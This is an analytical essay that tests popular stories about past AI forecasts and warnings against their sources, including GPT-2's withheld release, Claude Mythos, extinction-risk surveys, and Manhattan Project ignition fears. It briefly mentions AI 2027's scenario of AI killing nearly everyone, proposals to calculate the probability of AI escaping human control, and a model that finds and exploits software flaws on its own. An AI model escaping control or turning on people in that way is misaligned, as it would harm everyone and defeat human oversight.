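In a similar story, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known doubter, declares that no computer could beat him at chess and then loses to one. He did lose to a program called Mac Hack in 1967. But according to *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), he had written that as of 1965 no available program could beat an amateur, and that one had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. His claim was about existing programs, so losing to a new one two years later does not make it false.

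Dreyfus was responsible for some of the confusion, because he often wrote that a task was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the day. Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's 1965 report to be weak, but after reading it he judged its criticisms of those methods largely correct. He admitted that he could not know what he would have thought of it without fifty years of hindsight.

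### Did broken promises cause an AI winter?

In many histories, the early promises failed, governments withdrew their money in the 1970s, and research entered a "first AI winter". Some of the cuts were real. In 1966 an American committee found that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In Britain, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972), a survey of the field for the council that funded it, included a section titled "Past Disappointments". The British government then stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities.

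Besides disappointment, the Mansfield Amendment also made American military funding harder to get. This law required the Pentagon's research agency to support work with a military purpose, and that requirement did not depend on whether Simon's or Minsky's forecasts had come true.

The historian Thomas Haigh argues that there was no AI winter in the 1970s. His *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023) describes growing AI organisations and rising conference attendance, along with a continuing struggle for funds. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, he adds that seven AI textbooks appeared between 1971 and 1977 and that published discussion of AI grew steadily through the decade. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson went further in his history of AI, calling the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

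Haigh mostly measures people and publications, while the older story is about grants, so the two accounts conflict less than his title suggests. Particular programmes lost their funding while the field as a whole grew. But "winter" is a poor name for a decade of growth, and the cuts came at different times and for different reasons.

Haigh dates the real AI winter to the late 1980s, after a boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists to a narrow task, such as diagnosing blood infections. The computer maker DEC said two such systems saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Most companies could not afford anything similar, and the market collapsed.

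Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement of the 1980s was mainly about useful commercial products, so it would be a mistake to count it as a second failed promise of human-level machines. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three published individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992.

Some AI researchers described the bust before it happened. At a conference panel in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale asked his audience to imagine that within five years the Pentagon's AI programme had collapsed, every start-up had failed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter. McDermott presented it as an unlikely worst case, not a forecast, but much of it came true. The Pentagon gave up its flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle, at the end of 1987.

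### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

A common joke is that human-level AI has been twenty years away ever since the field began. The usual evidence is a 2012 study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, which examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of them gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were much like everyone else's.

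The cluster is striking, but "more than a third" is far less than "always", and the sample was unusual. The predictions came from a collection assembled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with AI risk. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from it and found that 18 came from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, 23 from one man's interviews in 2011 and 2012, and only five from the earliest AI scientists. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted the 1972 poll as a single prediction, although 63 people had answered it.

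Armstrong and Sotala also compared the predictions that had already failed with the whole set. Because the two groups looked alike, they inferred that recent predictions were probably flawed in the same way as the failed ones. AI Impacts found an error in this reasoning. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, three people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years respectively. If AI has not arrived by 2011, three of the 10-year predictions have failed, but only two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. Short predictions are overrepresented among the failures even though forecasters' habits have not changed. So if the failures resemble the whole set, forecasters' habits probably have changed.

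AI Impacts then found that predictions from before and after 2000 were very similar, which is some evidence against the later ones if the earlier methods were bad. But all six public statements from before 1980 predicted a shorter wait for human-level AI than the overall median of 30 years. If early and late forecasters had been alike, the chance of this would be $(1/2)^6$, or about 1.6 percent. The pioneers who spoke publicly seem to have been more optimistic than later forecasters, though the computer scientists polled in 1972 were not.

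Repeating "twenty years" can also be reasonable. Someone who thinks there is a 3.4 percent chance of a breakthrough every year should expect a 50 percent chance within 20 years, because $0.966^{20} \approx 0.5$. If a year passes without one and nothing else changes, the right answer is still 20 years. Giving the same answer for decades is a reason to ask what the forecasters have learned, but it doesn't prove them wrong.

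People who doubt present forecasts can fairly cite Simon, Good and Minsky, who all put serious forecasts in writing and were wrong by decades. Their record is a good reason not to rely on the confidence of a few leading researchers. It does not show that the field as a whole expected human-level machines within a generation, since nearly three-quarters of those who answered the 1972 survey chose 50 years or more.

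## Are recent AI warnings and forecasts being remembered accurately?

Several of the best-known recent AI warnings and forecasts are misremembered, even though most of the originals are only a few years old and anyone can read them online. Doubters say that people worried about AI have already raised false alarms, and their usual example is GPT-2, which OpenAI supposedly called too dangerous to release. People worried about AI often cite a survey in which half of AI researchers supposedly gave a 10 percent chance of human extinction. Both stories have a factual basis but leave out important details.

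### GPT-2 and "too dangerous to release"

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives the reason as "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It lists misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, and spam or phishing, and does not mention human extinction. OpenAI also wrote of its decision that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

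The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from headlines and does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. The Guardian's headline said that the text generator "may be too dangerous to release, say creators". The next day, Cockburn (2019) dropped the "may be" in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*. The full headline of Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator*, which credits the Guardian, also omits "may be". Cockburn quoted OpenAI's actual reason further down, so people who kept reading could have noticed the difference.

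The phrase isn't an absurd paraphrase, since OpenAI did withhold the model because people might misuse it. But it leaves out the doubt and suggests something much worse than spam. In 2019, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called a version of the phrase an "overwrought headline."

OpenAI was partly to blame for the coverage. Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who work on language were mostly critical, and that some thought OpenAI only wanted publicity. According to The Next Web, one language researcher, Matt Gardner, complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher he knew of had. The digital rights group EFF objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up.

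In May 2019 OpenAI switched to what it called a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions so that people could study each one before the next came out. Developers measure a model's size in parameters, the numbers it learns during training. The February version had 124 million, the May version 355 million and the August version 774 million. Synced (2019) reported the release of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model on 5 November.

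The research in between gave some support to the original worry. In August OpenAI described a Cornell study in which 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Another team showed that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda for their cause. But OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had already replicated GPT-2, so withholding it could only delay misuse briefly.

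When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weaker evidence of a false alarm than it looks, because the statement covers nine months in which most people could use only the smaller versions. OpenAI added that it could not be aware of every threat.

In 2024 Jack Clark, who helped write the original GPT-2 announcement, compared the decision to a trade in which someone is right about the future but wrong about the timing (quoted in Simon Willison, *GPT-2 five years later*, 2024). By then anyone could train a model of that class for about $20. Clark's view seems fair, since machine-written spam and fake articles did become common, but they came with later, better models.

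OpenAI's account of the episode is also disputed. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead and another author of the announcement, accused the company of rewriting history. He rejected the suggestion that its caution had rested on an outdated belief that artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most tasks) would arrive in a sudden jump, writing that "none of it" had. The 2019 announcement supports him, because all the reasons it gives concern people misusing generated text.

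### The phrase returns with Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, which Clark and other former OpenAI employees had founded, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and testing, says the company did this largely because of the model's hacking abilities. Without human help, the model had found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers during tests and worked out how to exploit them. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low, and a footnote adds that its safety policy had not required the restriction.

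Journalists soon brought back the phrase from 2019. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* puts it in quotation marks, as something OpenAI "declared" about GPT-2. In June, a photo caption in Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) stated that Anthropic had "initially deemed the model too dangerous to release". Anthropic itself wrote, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", as reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*. It added that it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards.

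The phrase fits Mythos better than it fitted GPT-2, because the evidence was much stronger. In 2019 OpenAI had samples of fluent text and a list of possible misuses. Anthropic could point to specific software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On a test that used flaws in the Firefox browser, the previous model had produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

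Most of these results came from Anthropic, which had something to gain from them. Willison remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he expected the caution was warranted this time. Just Security reports that a British government institute tested the model independently and found a "step up" in its hacking ability over other leading models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the first 50 or so partners had used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. So GPT-2 is a poor reason to dismiss the warning about Mythos.

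People may come to remember that Anthropic called the model too dangerous and then released it anyway two months later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) comes close to saying this, but explains the difference. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Alongside it, Anthropic released Mythos 5, a version for users who already had access to Mythos Preview.

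The timing is still awkward for Anthropic. On 2 June it wrote that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards" that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed. A week later it called its safeguards "now robust enough for a general release". Critics can fairly ask what changed. Anthropic may have finished the safeguards that week, or it may have been too gloomy on 2 June.

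The phrase has continued to spread. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the Axios headline as "too unsafe to release". The headline of Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models* (2026) changes this to "too dangerous to release", in quotation marks. The meaning is almost the same, but readers will assume that the employees used those words.

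### Has anyone predicted an AI catastrophe that did not happen?

At a *New York Times* event in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who is worried about AI, then looked for the false alarms. She read several accusations like Roose's, none of which cited a failed prediction. She also asked on Twitter for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had proved false, and none of the replies met her standard.

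This is some evidence that such predictions are rare, since her opponents would have enjoyed supplying one. But fewer than 10,000 people saw her request, and her followers were mostly on her side of the debate, as she acknowledged. Her standard was also strict, because it excluded even weekly warnings that disaster might be near if they never gave a date.

One of the accusations, in *Forbes*, treated three documents from the spring of 2023 as claims that AI was an immediate danger. None of them gives a date for a catastrophe:

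- In the "pause letter", which the Future of Life Institute organised, the signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Six months was the length of the pause they wanted. They asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but did not predict when that might happen.
- The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
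- In *Time*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". This is a conditional forecast, and no company claims to have built such a system.

Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to say when he expects this to happen. Hastings-Woodhouse conceded that people have every right to be suspicious of a disaster that forecasters can always postpone. But if Yudkowsky really has no idea of the date, it would be wrong for him to invent one just so that others can score it.

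Hastings-Woodhouse took the proposals for regulation more seriously as evidence against her side. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, suggested strict rules for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It thought models of this size could threaten humanity's existence if their goals were badly wrong. But Meta had already published a model above the lower limit that summer, and nothing terrible had happened. She thought the limit was a mistake, but she didn't count it as a failed prediction because people can want rules against a danger they consider unlikely.

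That distinction is correct, just as buying fire insurance is not a forecast of a fire. It does not protect every warning from the evidence, though. Suppose that every model above some limit had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of getting through 100 such models safely would be

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

so a safe outcome would be little reason to change one's mind. For 500 models the chance falls to 0.7 percent, and anyone who still believed in the 1 percent risk would have some explaining to do.

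One person who replied to Hastings-Woodhouse said that StopAI, a small protest group, had once warned of a sudden, extinction-level event from any model trained with more than 10²³ operations, demanded that companies delete all such models, and later removed the claim from its website. Hastings-Woodhouse could not confirm this, but said it would not surprise her and called it the clearest case of crying wolf she had found. If StopAI did make this warning, it was a bad one, since companies have trained many models above that limit and people use them every day. It would also be a fringe group's warning, which is weak evidence of what most worried researchers believed.

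Hastings-Woodhouse wrote that it will be fair to say her side cried wolf if, within ten years at most, nobody has built an AI capable of taking control from humanity. That makes her position testable by about 2035.

### Do half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of extinction?

In March 2023, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the *New York Times* that more than 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies had taken part in a 2022 survey. According to the essay, half of them gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from future AI. In a popular talk, Harris and Raskin shortened this to "50% of AI researchers".

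AI Impacts, which re-examined the 1972 poll, did run the survey. It went to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Recipients did not have to be senior or work for a leading company. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives the response rate as 17 percent, with about 740 people responding. AI Impacts asked only part of the group some of the questions, and worded the question about extinction in several ways. It ran a larger survey in 2023.

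| What the question asked for | 2022 median | 2023 median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% (149 people) | 5% (1,321 people) |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% (162 people) | 10% (661 people) |
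| Chance that AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | Not asked | 5% (655 people) |

The version in the talk, which mentions an inability to control AI, comes from the third question. The median answer was 10 percent, so at least half of the 162 people who answered it, or about 81, gave 10 percent or more. Critics are right that this is a tiny part of the field. But on the first question, which many more people answered, 48 percent also gave at least 10 percent. It is therefore roughly accurate to say that half of those who replied gave at least 10 percent, but the survey doesn't support the same claim about all AI researchers, because about five in six of the people who received it did not reply and may have had different views.

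The median answer was 5 percent, yet 48 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, because people like round numbers. Many choose 5 or 10 and hardly anyone chooses 7, so the median jumps between 5 and 10 when a few people change their answers. Someone can quote the 10 to sound alarming or the 5 to sound reassuring.

The answers also contradict each other. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the third probability should not be higher than the second. Different people answered the two questions, and the 2022 groups were small enough that the difference could be chance. But the same difference appeared in much larger groups in 2023, which suggests that mentioning a loss of control made extinction seem more likely.

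The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants from six publication venues and a response rate of about 15 percent. Depending on the question, 38 to 51 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Quoting that range is the most accurate short way to state the claim. It shows that many researchers take the danger seriously, but not that they can estimate it reliably.

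### How good are the surveys at forecasting AI?

Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 surveys with what happened, and his results are a good reason to be cautious about such numbers. In 2016, AI Impacts founder Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a school history essay. When Alexander checked in 2023, the researchers had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, and had picked the right year for the essay.

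The forecasts in the 2022 survey were much less accurate. By the time Alexander wrote, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all sooner than the researchers expected. AI had already reached some of these when the researchers predicted them for the future. ChatGPT achieved another five about three months after the survey closed, though they had expected those to take four to ten years.

Alexander suspects that many participants chose a number of years that sounded right for an easy, medium or hard problem, rather than calculating a date, and gave much the same number whenever anyone asked. That happened to work in 2016. Between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if the forecast had stayed the same number of years away.

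The wording of the question also affected the forecasts. In 2016, researchers who estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a median of 2061. Those who estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply gave a median of 2138, which is 77 years later, even though the two events are nearly the same.

The researchers' worst errors were about mathematics. In 2016 they expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam competition, a hard university mathematics contest, in 2051 and to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066. AI had done both by 2026, about 25 and 40 years earlier than they expected. The pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s had made the opposite mistake and expected progress too soon, so nobody can correct a new forecast simply by adding or subtracting a few years.

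### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He added, "It might be 10 years." The five-year period ended in 2021 and the ten-year period in November 2026.

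Radiologists did not disappear. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in the field, and radiologists' pay had risen a lot in ten years. AI has become very good at finding some problems in some kinds of scan, but radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, decide which scans to order, and perform procedures. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

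People usually retell Hinton's forecast as a prediction that radiologists would be out of work in five years. That leaves out his ten-year fallback and turns a claim about performance into one about jobs. But Hinton encouraged the reading about jobs. He compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down yet, and his advice to stop training them made sense only if their jobs were about to disappear. Even if his forecast about image analysis was only early, the advice was bad, because hospitals would now be short of radiologists if they had followed it.

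Hinton has since become one of the best-known people to warn about AI, so doubters often bring up his prediction about radiologists. That prediction is a fair reason to distrust his dates. In 2023 he expected AI to become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, and that period does not end until 2043.

### Amodei and 90 percent of code

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He expected programmers to keep deciding what a program should do and how to design it. The deadlines for the two forecasts were September 2025 and March 2026.

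He did not say whose code he meant. If he meant all the code in the world, the forecast had not come close to being true by the September deadline. Google's share, for example, was above 30 percent that spring. In October 2025 Amodei defended the forecast by saying it was true within Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with, a much narrower claim than most of his listeners would have understood in March.

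A year later, Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. This is strong evidence that Amodei was right about the direction, and that a large software company can reach 90 percent. But Anthropic builds the tool and has a strong incentive to use it, so its figure doesn't establish what happened at other companies. Supporters who cite it as proof that he was right are changing both the deadline and the scope of his prediction.

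Critics also misstate Amodei's forecast about the share of code AI would write, claiming he predicted that AI would replace 90 percent of programmers. That share is a poor measure of how many programmers lose their jobs, because a programmer can direct and check a machine that writes nearly every line. The forecast would have been easy to score if it had specified which programmers it covered and how to count code that people edit afterwards.

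### What *AI 2027* forecast

The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and three others in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and become far more capable than people. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, and in the other, people keep control.

Many people remember AI 2027 as a prediction that the world will end in 2027. In the story, AI overtakes human researchers that year, and the deaths come three years later. Kokotajlo's median for AI of that kind was 2028 when the piece came out, and some of his co-authors expected it even later. But it is too generous to defend the piece as only a scenario, because Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that the story was their best guess, and they chose to put 2027 in the title.

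Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the forecasts for 2025 in AI 2027, the scenario it had published in April 2025. Progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, while most of the other forecasts were on schedule. In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, this would take about 35 months, until March 2028.

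That calculation assumes a steady pace, and 2025 may not be a good guide to later years. The authors also graded their own work, although they published the details so others could disagree. The forecasts for 2025 were too fast but far from ridiculous. The important ones are about 2027 and later, so it is too early to call *AI 2027* a failure or a success.

### LeCun and the object on the table

People who doubt AI risk have made failed forecasts as well. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent critic of warnings about extinction, said on a podcast in January 2022 that language models could not learn some things, such as that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He believed that no text in the world explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" was "never gonna learn about this".

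Because he said "never", a single counterexample at any time would refute the forecast. One came within about a year, when OpenAI's models began answering the question correctly.

LeCun did not say that language models would never be useful or never improve, though his opponents often retell his forecast that way. He argued more broadly that a system trained only on text would lack a proper understanding of the physical world. His defenders can add that later models might have learned the answer from public discussion of his example. Even if they did, the forecast was wrong, because he had said that no amount of training on text would be enough, and models soon handled many similar questions he had not mentioned.

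## Are the stories cited in favour of caution any more accurate?

These stories are somewhat more accurate than the story that scientists in the 1970s predicted an ice age, because each is based on a real event. But people who worry about AI have also got important details wrong, usually by shortening a delay or treating a remembered remark as a measured probability. Two of their favourite stories come from nuclear physics. In one, an eminent scientist dismisses atomic energy the day before someone works out how to release it. In the other, the builders of the first atomic bomb knowingly risk igniting the atmosphere.

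### Rutherford's "moonshine" and Szilard's idea

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933. The next day *The Times* reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that the physicist Leo Szilard read the report, went for a walk in London and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concludes that the problem went from impossible to essentially solved in less than 24 hours, and that it is foolish to bet against human ingenuity.

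The physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes more of the *Times* report, which shows that Rutherford was discussing experiments that fire protons at atoms. He granted that a single collision could release far more energy than the proton carried, but said that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". Protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so very few protons get close enough to cause a reaction. The machine therefore uses much more energy than it produces, so Rutherford was right about these experiments.

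Other reports left out the protons. *Nature*'s *Atomic Transmutation* (1933) called all hopes of power from atomic transmutation "the merest moonshine", although it also predicted that the neutron would be "a very powerful weapon of research". In New Zealand, Rutherford's birthplace, the Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933) reported two days after the speech that experiments had proved the hopes of releasing the atom's energy "to be moonshine". Ten days later the Otago Daily Times' *Beliefs Shattered* (1933) carried the same news.

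But Rutherford also made a broader forecast, about every method and not only protons, and it was wrong. A. S. Eve's 1939 biography quotes him as saying at the same meeting that scientists could not control atomic energy to any commercially useful extent and were "not likely ever to be able to do so".

Russell's figure of 24 hours is less secure because it depends on Szilard's memory, recorded around 1960. Szilard recalled reading the speech in the newspapers in August, September or October of 1933 and thinking about it as he walked around London. The idea came to him as he crossed a road, but he gave no date for the walk.

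Szilard had also solved only part of the problem. He realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it would sustain a chain reaction. (Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them.) But he knew of no such element, and his first candidate, beryllium, did not work. He applied for a patent in the spring of 1934. Chemists in Berlin found the first evidence that uranium splits at the end of 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942, more than nine years after Rutherford's speech. An accurate version of the story would support Russell's point almost as well, since a leading expert doubted that anyone would ever harness atomic energy and others did it within a decade.

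### Did Rutherford mean it?

The historian John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford privately thought otherwise. *Advent calendar #23* quotes Jenkin's belief that Rutherford's negative statements were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the arrival of a terrible weapon.

Some evidence supports this. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that Rutherford feared atomic energy would be released before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace. Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, later recalled that Rutherford had privately advised him to keep an eye on nuclear research because it might one day matter to the country's defence.

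However, someone can fear an invention and still think it unlikely. Jenkin's theory also fits badly with a 1936 lecture, later published as *The Newer Alchemy*, in which Rutherford said that neutrons opened up new possibilities for obtaining energy from atoms, if anyone could find a way to produce them using little energy. He would hardly have pointed the public towards the right method if he were trying to hide the prospect of atomic energy. Rutherford was probably less certain than the word "moonshine" suggests, but the case that he deliberately misled people is weak.

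Edward Teller, who later helped to design the hydrogen bomb, told the interview archive Web of Stories that he had heard Rutherford spend 20 or 25 minutes dismissing people who thought nuclear energy could be released. Teller then realised that the "fool" Rutherford had in mind was Szilard. In Teller's version Szilard provoked the speech, the reverse of what happens in Russell's. Teller may have heard a different talk, and he admitted that he could not remember whether the talk he heard came before or after a conversation with Szilard.

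### What Wright and Fermi expected

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that important inventions very often seem decades away five years before they appear, even to the people who are about to make them. One of his examples is from 1901, two years before the Wright brothers achieved powered flight, when Wilbur told his brother that it was fifty years away.

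Wright told this story himself, in a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908. He was recalling what he had said to Orville after a disappointing summer, when their glider had produced far less lift than they had calculated. He added that he had avoided making predictions ever since. Other versions are more dramatic. In another account, Wilbur said he had not expected flight in their lifetime, and a 1943 biography approved by Orville gives the figure as a thousand years.

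Yudkowsky used the most modest version of Wright's remark. It is also fairly credible, because hindsight bias usually leads people to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were, and Wright remembered his as less accurate. Still, Wright was discouraged when he made the remark, and he was back at Kitty Hawk with a better glider the following year.

Yudkowsky's other example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 "voiced 90% confidence" that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Three years later, Fermi built the first reactor. This story comes from Szilard, who recorded it about twenty years after the event. According to Szilard, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi answered ten per cent. Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it.

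Yudkowsky's version keeps the arithmetic correct but changes the meaning. Someone who gives an event a 10 percent chance does not think it is impossible, and the reactor's success does not show that Fermi's estimate was bad. Fermi also began experiments on the question within weeks. Yudkowsky adds that Fermi supposedly put useful fission power fifty years away, but says he did not keep the citation.

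Even if both stories were accurate, they could not show that such mistakes happen "very often". People retell Wright's remark because he was wrong, and few would repeat an inventor's prediction of "fifty years" that turned out to be right.

### The chance of igniting the atmosphere

In July 2026, researchers at several AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that one of them, Alex Zhao of OpenAI, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier* reproduces his full comment, in which he wrote that the project's scientists "thought they might ignite all of the oxygen in the atmosphere" and tested the bomb anyway. Others add that the scientists had calculated the chance of this as three in a million.

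The worry was real, although it was mainly about nitrogen. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Teller suggested that a bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, releasing energy that would heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion. Hans Bethe, who soon became head of the project's theoretical division, examined the idea and told Horgan that he had found it "incredibly unlikely" (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

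The best-known calculation is in a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in August 1946, a year after the first test, code-named Trinity. They reasoned that the fire could spread only if hot air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost it by radiation. Where they were unsure of the physics, they chose the assumption that made the fire more likely to spread. For instance, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided hard enough, and that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most they thought likely.

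The losses were still always larger than the gains. The ratio of losses to gains was lowest, about 1.6, at a temperature slightly above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. The authors found this margin disquieting, so they also asked whether a bomb could heat enough air to that temperature.

The fastest particles from the fusion would travel about 57 metres through air, so a fire could sustain itself only in a ball of at least that radius. Such a ball contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei, and at 10 MeV each has an average energy of 15 MeV. Splitting a kilogram of bomb material releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV. Ignoring the electrons, which would need heating too, the material required is

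$$\frac{4\times10^{31}\times 15}{5\times10^{26}} \approx 1.2\times10^{6}\ \text{kg}$$

or 1,200 tonnes. The Trinity bomb split roughly one kilogram, and the report estimated that at most 1 percent of a bomb's energy could heat the air in this way. Trinity therefore fell short by a factor of about 100 million.

The report gives no probability of disaster. It says it is "unreasonable to expect" that the reaction could spread, but mentions a "distant possibility" of some more complicated type of burning and recommends further work.

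### Where "three in a million" came from

The three-in-a-million figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959, after interviewing Arthur Compton, who had run the project's Chicago laboratory. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck wrote that Compton would let the work continue only if the chance was below three in a million, and that the calculations had put it slightly lower. Three in a million was therefore the threshold for stopping the project, and Buck gave no exact figure for the risk.

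Compton gave no number when he told the story in his own memoir, published three years earlier. He wrote that nobody should build the bombs without firmly concluding that they could not explode the air or the sea. Bethe later said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Nobody has produced a wartime calculation that gives the figure.

The number has also changed. Horgan gives it as "slightly less" than one in three million, about a ninth of three in a million. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a very powerful AI would escape human control. A news report quoted in *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) repeats the smaller figure and attributes it to Compton's interview. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's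 A-bomb tests* states it as a fact about the test.

### How sure were the scientists in 1945?

Some scientists were less sure than Bethe later suggested. He told Horgan in 1991 that the idea of a bomb igniting the atmosphere was "absolute nonsense" and that he had been completely certain at the time. But shortly after the war he had told a Senate committee only that it seemed "extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the air or the sea, according to Time. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the scientists were then extrapolating further from known facts. James Conant, a senior administrator who watched the test, briefly thought that the atmosphere had caught fire.

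*Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) includes a comment by the nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein, who suspects that Bethe was tired of the question and played down the earlier concern. Wellerstein also notes that Teller asked another group to redo the calculation in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test. The group reached essentially the same conclusion.

*Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier* goes too far in the other direction by saying that the probability of igniting the atmosphere was zero. Physicists see it that way now, but in 1945 the calculation might have missed something. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. An error of that size would not have ignited the atmosphere, but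 it shows why a reassuring calculation needs checking.

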